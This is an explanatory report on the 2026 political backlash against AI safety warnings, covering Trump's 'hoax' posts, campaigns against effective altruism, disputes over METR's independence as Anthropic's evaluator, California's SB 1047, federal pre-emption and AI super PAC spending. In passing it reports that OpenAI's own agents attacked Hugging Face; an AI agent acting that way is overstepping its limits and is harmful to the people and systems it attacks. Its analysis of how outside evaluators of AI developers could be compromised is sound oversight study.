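Trump's first response was fairly mild. Huang and Isaac's article quotes him telling reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but that negative forces were warning about things that would not happen. He was much blunter the next day in six posts on his social network. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes his announcement that he was "breaking another Hoax", the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world. NDTV Profit's *Trump's AI Message* reports that about 20 minutes later he added Ukraine and his two impeachments to a list of hoaxes that already included the Russia investigation and global warming.

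Two days after Amodei's essay came out, Trump tried to discredit the people warning about AI as well as the claim itself. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*, he described them as revolutionaries "for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that the public would soon find out whom they were working for.

Trump had spoken differently in a television interview in February 2024, when he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". His example was a faked video of himself, so the remark does not prove that he later changed his mind about an AI takeover.

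Trump had other reasons to dismiss the fear. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, writes that the administration worried about losing ground to China and that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares had pushed up. Outlook India reported that share prices fell that Monday, partly because of the alarm about AI. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* adds that Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars spent on shares in companies with AI projects, including Nvidia and Microsoft. He would have had these reasons to sound calm even without Amodei's essay, which gave him an occasion to do so.

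The administration publicly called the danger a hoax but was prepared to back a precaution against it. Before the end of the month, Anthropic and other developers had signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### The campaign against effective altruism

Officials also attacked effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) traces the campaign to the days after Amodei's essay. A Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks called groups linked to the movement the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused effective altruists of trying to force the US military into submission,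 a complaint that had little to do with the pace of AI research.

A memo criticizing effective altruism followed. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that it was circulating in the White House but that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. News agencies have called it a White House memo. It says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp refers to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among those who built the movement's network, and calls their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". It also discusses abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of these directly to Amodei, and mentions the founder of FTX.

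Amodei's call for a slower pace seems to be only part of the reason the memo was about him, since Altman, Musk and Hassabis had asked for the same thing. Curi and Caputo's sources considered Amodei an easy foil because of his politics as well as his focus on safety, and his company had already quarrelled seriously with the administration that year. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

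Dario Amodei denies belonging to the effective altruism movement, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, but both have close ties to it. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's best-known charities, once shared a home with Dario and later married Daniela. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing inspired the movement's founders, at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. He writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he thinks the movement's concern about superintelligence is what angered the administration.

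The attack did not stop people from joining. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), published two months later, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism said the movement was "on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. He is not a neutral judge, and conference attendance is a weak measure of influence in Washington, but he probably would not have cited it if the movement had lost most of its audience.

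### Ten thousand tweets

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind the hostility on X. Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors and criticises AI companies, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and pick out dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary, and attacking METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and that Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator.

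All nine were long-standing, but each rose sharply right after Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. Amodei's essay four days later probably drew attention to METR. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to industry or government. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and political groups opposed to AI regulation, one of which does not disclose its donors. But some of the most active accounts had no known industry ties, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. A few were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses safety fears as industry hype.

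Johnston concludes that industry insiders and political groups are largely promoting the story that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote fear of AI, and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion.

His method can't show the industry's share of the hostile posts, because that would require a random sample of all of them. He looked for accounts that were pushing the narrative and described those, so a thousand ordinary users who each posted one hostile tweet might hardly appear. A watchdog that campaigns against AI companies would also welcome evidence that they were behind the hostility, although he did report the accounts that didn't fit a simple version of that explanation.

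The timing of the hostile posts is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems. Coxon's thread had more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. When so many people read the same thread at once, critics and supporters will both respond at the same time without anyone organising them. Hostile posts should also increase as the total number of posts does, so a rise in their number does not by itself show that they make up a larger share of the conversation.

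Instructions, payments, or identical wording sent out before the news broke would be much better evidence of coordination. Andreessen Horowitz's funding of some of the political groups shows an organised interest in the outcome, but not that anyone told the accounts what to post that week.

Even so, the tweets are good evidence for the first step in Bostrom's prediction, because they show opponents mobilising in response to identifiable statements. Johnston says the quarrel came to a head on 8 September, six weeks after more than 1,000 employees had asked for the means to slow down. Coxon's demand was no clearer than theirs, but Coxon reached many more people. That fits the theory that countermovements form when a movement looks likely to succeed, whether its request is radical or moderate.

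### The same story in reverse

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, investigated supporters of a slowdown and reported a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for one. It said they used the attack on Hugging Face, the July statement and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over the debate on AI safety.

Its evidence is mostly about personal connections. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the July statement organisational support. Guidelight's head, Page Hedley, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. The founders of METR and of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, have had accounts since 2014, and a researcher who co-wrote the two groups' report on the Hugging Face attack has had one since 2021. Redwood's founder once dated a woman who later went to prison over the collapse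 of FTX. Two members of Congress who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure had taken donations from Anthropic.

Some of these facts do not bear on the charge. The newspaper mentions that Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025, received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the money must have come before he held that post. Pointing out that Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir would likewise prove nothing about the article, even though Palantir sells software to the US military and its technology chief likened concern for AI safety to Marxism.

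The evidence about Coxon is stronger. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted the thread, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI disaster. Coxon very likely planned his publicity, as people who resign in protest often do, and some allies very likely knew when to look.

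Shared backgrounds are much weaker evidence than the interview, for a reason that applies to Johnston's map of accounts as well. What matters is how much likelier the evidence is if the charge is true than if it is false:

new odds of a plot = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there was a plot ÷ chance of the evidence if there was none)

Effective altruists funded much of the early research on AI safety, so people in the field would probably know one another and share funders whether or not there was a plot. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding such ties is 95 per cent if there was a plot and 90 per cent if there was none. Someone who thought a plot 50 per cent likely should then raise that to about 51 per cent after finding them. Ties between venture capitalists and accounts that oppose regulation are only slightly more surprising.

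The Stanford Review also can't explain the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, which began its story. Nobody has suggested that effective altruists arranged the attack. The newspaper calls it a "standalone cybersecurity incident" that activists manipulated, which assumes rather than shows that there was no wider danger.

### Regulatory capture

Vance, Sacks, Gomez and Gurley all charged, in different versions, that leading developers use fear to get rules that smaller companies can't meet. Trump, by contrast, asked in one post when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right about the effect of the rules, Sacks can't also be right that Amodei wants them for profit.

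In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives three replies. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, have also warned about AI. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey, and Hinton worked for Google until 2023, but neither point suggests that Anthropic invented such widespread concern.

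In his second reply, Alexander notes that Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence and human survival in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. That year he hired Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy, and Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid such a race. The Stanford Review treats Hedley's career as a sign of a plot in 2026, but Alexander's history makes it look like one man working on the same idea for nine years.

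Finally, he argues that any such plot would be "incredibly dumb". The events of September give this some support. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while its chief executive's warnings helped to push share prices down, and a company trying only to impress investors would probably have issued the warnings at another time.

Alexander shows fairly convincingly that the warnings are sincere. But a developer may believe its own warnings about extinction and still write a rule that happens to suit it, and that rule would hurt a small competitor just as much as one written in bad faith. The stronger version of the capture charge is therefore about the text of the rules and who enforces them.

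Some of the people who make that version of the charge work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In his view, the draft had good provisions but would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin works for a group that The Stanford Review links to effective altruism through the group's donors. He publicly criticised Anthropic for the bill and for abandoning its promise to slow down on its own if it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had cost the company money, including supporting a California safety law and delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos. The dispute is hard to reconcile with the idea that groups with such donors speak for Anthropic.

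### Who pays METR

The dispute over METR involves a more specific version of the same charge. If companies agree to slow down, somebody has to check that they do, and Amodei named the evaluator METR as an example of who might. On 14 September, the newsletter writer Kevin Bass (2026) claimed in a post on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

Bass argues that METR depends on a network of donors who have more to give as Anthropic grows. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruist causes, put his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, which Bass identifies as Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the main backer of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Bass concludes that an unfavourable report on Anthropic would reduce the money from which METR hopes to be paid. He adds that the same donors fund journalism about AI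 danger, which he thinks creates demand for evaluators.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the charge without checking it, but gives useful figures on the donated holding. Forbes put it at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, so it was worth at most about $7.7 billion. Bass treats that maximum as the actual value. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Neither reply quite answers Bass, because a foundation can grow richer and give more without benefiting its founder.

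On the payroll claim, METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It names the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences among its donors, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. It does acknowledge using "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost a great deal.

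SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces one remaining link through $10 million that METR recently received from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits that he can't prove it. METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, and if the grant is part of that sum, it makes up about a seventh of it. Bass overlooked a possible second link. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

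These links would bias a report only if METR cared more about a donor's investments than about its reputation for accuracy, the favourable report noticeably raised Anthropic's value, and the donor passed some of the gain on to METR. Nobody has shown that any of this happened. Thezvi notes that METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low, a verdict that both admirers and suspicious critics could cite.

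Gyges's other arguments are stronger than the one about money. METR disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a building it shared with some of them. An accountant with ties like these would usually have to withdraw from an audit. METR also had only about 35 employees, some of whom didn't evaluate models, to oversee a company with thousands. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic could end the arrangement with METR when it liked. Gyges wants stricter oversight than Amodei offered, by an outside body with legal powers.

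Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish its findings. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

A ban on holding equity does not address most of the concerns of the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who has no sympathy for predictions of AI doom. In November, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, described overlaps in board members, staff and donors among the twelve organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had published conditions for embedded evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he wrote that the forum's independence standard ignores recent jobs and pending job offers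 when checking employment, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot remove evaluators' fear of not being invited back. In his invented example, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation.

A month after the accusations, METR had more access to Anthropic than before, so it had not been marginalised. Protos describes the agreement as lasting eight weeks, after which Anthropic would presumably decide whether METR could stay.

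## Lobbying and election spending on AI regulation

Public records show large, organised opposition to AI rules in the United States since 2024. These records include legislators' votes and the reports of donors and spending that super PACs must file. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Most of the disputes were over safety plans, audits and whether states may require them, and hardly any were over a pause.

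### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by advanced AI. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, and versions of them altered at a cost of more than $10 million, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut down any copy of a model they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did more than $500 million of damage.

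The text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but let them go on training and testing it, so the bill was not a pause. Kohler and Klaus (2024) write in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that American law already requires companies to take reasonable care that their products do not hurt people. They see the bill mostly as a clarification of that duty.

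The opposition was still fierce. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in a letter that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised another letter, and OpenAI sent its own. Lovely complains in *Lies and deception* that OpenAI's letter made few arguments of its own and relied on the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress. Kohler and Klaus report that opponents called the bill's premise an alarmist fantasy, which fits the prediction that companies and officials will play down risk. But opponents also argued that the bill would damage openly shared models and intrude on the federal government's responsibility for national security, and someone who takes the risk seriously could believe either of those things.

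Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) examines claims made by the bill's opponents. Some said developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Y Combinator's letter said developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", but developers could have been convicted of perjury only if they stated something they knew to be false. Several opponents said the bill would burden start-ups and academics, although few start-ups or academics could spend $100 million on training a model.

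The fourth claim was partly fair. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said the shutdown requirement would end the open sharing of models, because a developer can't switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. A June amendment had exempted copies and altered versions outside the developer's control, but another clause still seemed to cover every model, and legislators didn't fix it until the final text. Brookings also accepts that an earlier draft was flawed because it could have left a developer liable for a model that others had altered beyond recognition.

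Even the inaccurate claims had an effect. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with the weaker "reasonable care" and dropped the perjury penalty. But they made their biggest concession to Anthropic, a company that warns about catastrophe. At its request, they barred the state's attorney general from suing over poor safety practices until harm had happened or was imminent.

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which might give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored whether a model was used for anything risky. He still wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

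Supporters of SB 1047 did not believe Newsom's explanation for vetoing it. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi points out that Newsom had warned weeks earlier of a chilling effect on small developers, then objected that the bill left them out. In thezvi's view, the real reason was lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions or worry about the industry. Newsom's statements do contradict each other, but this does not show which of these motives led to the veto. If he was worried about the industry, he might have vetoed the bill without any lobbying.

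Newsom asked Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, and two other academics to help develop a replacement. This gave Li the kind of access that Bostrom expects safety researchers to lose, but it did not end the effort to regulate AI.

### How companies influence policy

In January and February 2024, while Wiener was preparing his bill, Kevin Wei interviewed people who worked on AI policy about what companies were doing to shape it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed each of them a table of ways to influence policy and asked what they would add and which ways mattered most at the time. Two of his colleagues then classified the answers independently.

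| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that called it important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda: deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or collaborating with academics | 10 |
| Managing information: withholding it, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
| Using the prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
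| Influencing the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The low count for donations suggests that campaign money alone is a poor measure of influence. One interviewee described companies telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating AI to win an arms race with China. Another, a former congressional staff member, said companies preferred to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their critics. Officials who accept the industry's view of the problem may not need a donation to act on it, and filings do not record the conversations that persuaded them.

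The team counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy met this definition in early 2024. The majority worried more that companies would get weak rules or none than that they would get strict rules to keep out competitors, which only three discussed. One of the three thought it made little sense to accuse companies of this, because a single training run might cost a billion dollars, which already keeps most competitors out. That argument counts against the claim by David Sacks and others that leading developers exaggerate danger to obtain rules their rivals can't meet.

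The study is limited because Wei did not choose the interviewees at random and asked only about harmful influence by companies in the United States. The number of people who mention a method also doesn't measure how well it works. Most of the interviewees belonged to institutions that compete with industry for officials' attention, so they may notice industry's lobbying more than their own.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) instead read news articles about large international AI events. They identified 27 patterns of corporate influence, many familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Journalists write about influence when it is visible or scandalous, so this method probably misses the quiet meetings that Wei's interviewees described.

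Wei and colleagues also cite a count of lobbyists working on AI in Washington, which rose by 120 per cent from 2022 to 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of the 2023 total. The first pause letter appeared in March 2023, but companies would also have hired lobbyists because GPT-4 came out that month and Congress began to consider AI laws that year.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that California enacted SB 53, a second bill by Wiener, a year to the day after the veto. Legislators had drawn on the report by Newsom's advisers, and the bill was milder than SB 1047. Only large frontier developers need a full safety framework, while those with revenue below $500 million need only a simpler transparency report, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. Under the bill, developers need not be able to shut a model down, according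 to another Assembly analysis.

New York and Illinois also passed frontier safety laws. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote his state's law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Safety advocates lost in California in 2024 and then won in three large states, though with less demanding rules than they had first proposed.

Companies that disliked state AI laws had more to gain from federal pre-emption, a rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, than from fighting in every state capital. In mid-2025 Senator Ted Cruz put a provision into a budget bill that would have taken federal money from states that enforced AI laws during the next ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, moved to remove it, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

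Cruz said in September that the idea of preempting state AI laws was "not at all dead", according to Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Republican leaders tried and failed again that December. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* describes both attempts as additions to unrelated bills.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration found onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had still not finished its list of onerous laws, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

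Colorado is the best evidence that the pressure had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that opposes pre-emption, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the original law mainly covered companies that use AI for high-risk decisions, so the case doesn't show how states treat warnings about catastrophe.

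In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework that asked for a light national standard in place of state rules. The Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quotes a post by Sacks saying the framework was "in response to a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". His explanation may be incomplete, but he had no obvious reason to hide a quarrel with pause campaigners, since he attacked them openly elsewhere.

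Three months later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a discussion draft, summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI. In return, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft included the central ideas of SB 1047, which opponents had called alarmist less than two years earlier.

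The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. After the November elections, Trahan proposed what she calls floor pre-emption, under which the federal rules would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

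The disagreement is partly about time. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel on 1 December at which the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that small businesses suffer most from conflicting ones. Neither man's argument depends on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have overridden much state law, so support for pre-emption is not a reliable sign that a company dismisses that danger.

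### Leading the Future and its opponents

In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal rules instead of state ones. It began with more than $100 million in commitments. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The network also includes separate committees for each party and a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million.

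Its organisers copied the strategy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The strategy is to raise a large fund, spend heavily against one or two critics, and support friendly candidates in both parties. If it works, other legislators avoid the subject, and the super PAC never has to spend most of its money.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Its Democratic arm spent about $8.2 million against him, while Public First, a rival network partly funded by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June by 35 per cent to 39, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays figures from CNBC. The side that spent almost twice as much lost, so anyone who attributes the result to money would also need to explain why the larger sum had less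 effect.

Leading the Future had kept an expert on AI safety out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group had also angered people whose support it needed. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October a spokesman for Conway, one of the few prominent Democrats among the donors, said Conway would not give again.

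Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network had spent only $28.4 million by 16 October and still had more than $20 million in cash. Some of its recent spending had supported candidates who disagreed with it. One $200,000 purchase supported Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. New groups were also raising money on the other side. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in donations and had spent $1.2 million against candidates supported by Leading the Future, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending.

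Public First was by far the largest of these. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found that its main fund had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. One frontier developer was therefore funding a campaign for stricter rules while the president of another spent his own money on a campaign against them. AI firms were divided in this election, rather than closing ranks as Bostrom's sentence has them doing.

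### The November results

| Group | Aim | Spending reported after the election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Stricter rules | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
| Guardrails Alliance | Defeat candidates backed by the AI industry | More than $1 million against two House candidates | Both lost |

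The totals for the two large networks, and their results, come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg article. Public First's figure is self-reported. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives the results for Guardrails Alliance. Leading the Future's total has risen too much since mid-October for the increase to be all late advertising for congressional candidates. CNBC counted about $34 million in spending by the group on those races, based on filings up to 20 October. The higher figure may include state contests and activities that the earlier counts left out, so the difference does not necessarily mean that spending suddenly surged.

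Leading the Future's record of 41 winners looks impressive until one considers which candidates it chose. The effect of a donation is

chance of winning with the money − chance of winning without it.

If a group supports 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95 per cent chance of winning, and 8 others, each with a 50 per cent chance, it should expect 42 winners (38 + 4) even if its money changes nothing. These odds are invented, but the network did spend much of its money on candidates in safe seats. Public First's lower success rate may reflect harder races rather than worse use of its money.

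The close races are not much more informative, because Democrats did so well nationally, winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The most conspicuous losing candidates backed by Leading the Future were all Republicans: Darline Graham in South Carolina, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. The network and an allied committee had put more than $4 million into Graham's race, in a state Trump had won by 18 points two years before. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, and its Democrats did better. Both groups' results therefore look much like those of the election as a whole, in which many voters were judging the president.

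One Florida race shows how poorly party labels matched the dispute over AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm supported Representative Jared Moskowitz in his primary, while a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules supported his eventual Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but it is hard to tell from the result whether his voters wanted light AI rules or would have voted for any Democrat.

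Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who beat Republican incumbents partly by campaigning against data centres. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) quotes an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, so the result does not separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction.

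Safety advocates gained some allies in the House. Public First had supported Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law, and both won seats. More than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that November, and one of its leaders was Moran, whom Leading the Future had supported. A caucus like this gives safety researchers more lawmakers to advise, although access to lawmakers is one of the things they are supposed to lose after a backlash.

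Leading the Future also cannot count on everyone it helped. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Others it helped, such as Jimmy Panetta of California, take positions closer to its own.

The network may need only a few reliable allies, though, because blocking a law takes less support than passing one. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The network's spokesman made the first point after the election. If the FRONTIER Act fails next year in a divided Senate, the donors could get much of what they wanted despite a bad election, but the state laws would remain in force.

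### Dates, targets and motives

Filings are better evidence of a group's intentions than of its results. They record how much it spent, when, and whom it supported or opposed. They don't establish why a donor gave or what a legislator would have done without the money, though the dates can rule out some explanations.

| Campaign | When it began | Earlier pause call | Event closer to its aim |
|---|---|---|---|
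| Andreessen Horowitz's promise to fund candidates | December 2023 | The six-month pause letter, nine months before | Governments had begun to draft AI rules |
| Opposition to SB 1047 | 2024 | The same letter, about a year before | The bill itself |
| Cruz's ten-year ban on enforcing state laws | Mid-2025 | The same letter, more than two years before | The spread of state AI bills |
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | The same letter, 29 months before | The Senate's 99 to 1 vote the month before |
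| Building the Future, a linked super PAC that supports data centres | By autumn 2026 | The data-centre moratorium bill, about six months before | Local restrictions on data centres, and the moratorium bill |

The statement calling for a ban on superintelligence came out in October 2025, two months after Leading the Future launched, so it can't have prompted the network's creation. The 2023 letter is early enough to have contributed to all of these campaigns, but each has a more immediate explanation. Andreessen Horowitz's promise is the most likely to have been a reaction to the letter, because it came in the same year. The firm said it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who would "kill America's advanced technological future". One of Wei's interviewees recalled that elected officials took this as opposition to any rules for general-purpose AI. Such rules would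 include annual audits as well as a pause.

Building the Future is the campaign that most closely matches a call for a pause. Investors funded the committee to defend data centres after Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez had asked for a halt to building them. But residents in many places were fighting construction without reference to the Sanders bill, and a company with a project to protect had reason to worry about those residents first.

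Leading the Future spent far more against Bores, who wrote a law on safety plans, than against anyone else, even though other legislators had proposed an actual halt. His law had passed, while the moratorium bill had little chance, and he was running in an open contest that money might influence. This choice of target fits the theory that countermovements respond to signs of success.

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC opposed to strict AI rules, reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. During that quarter, employees of frontier developers asked for the means to slow down, Coxon resigned in front of an audience of millions, and Amodei called for a slower pace. If such calls drove opponents to mobilise, large donations to the super PAC would have been likely.

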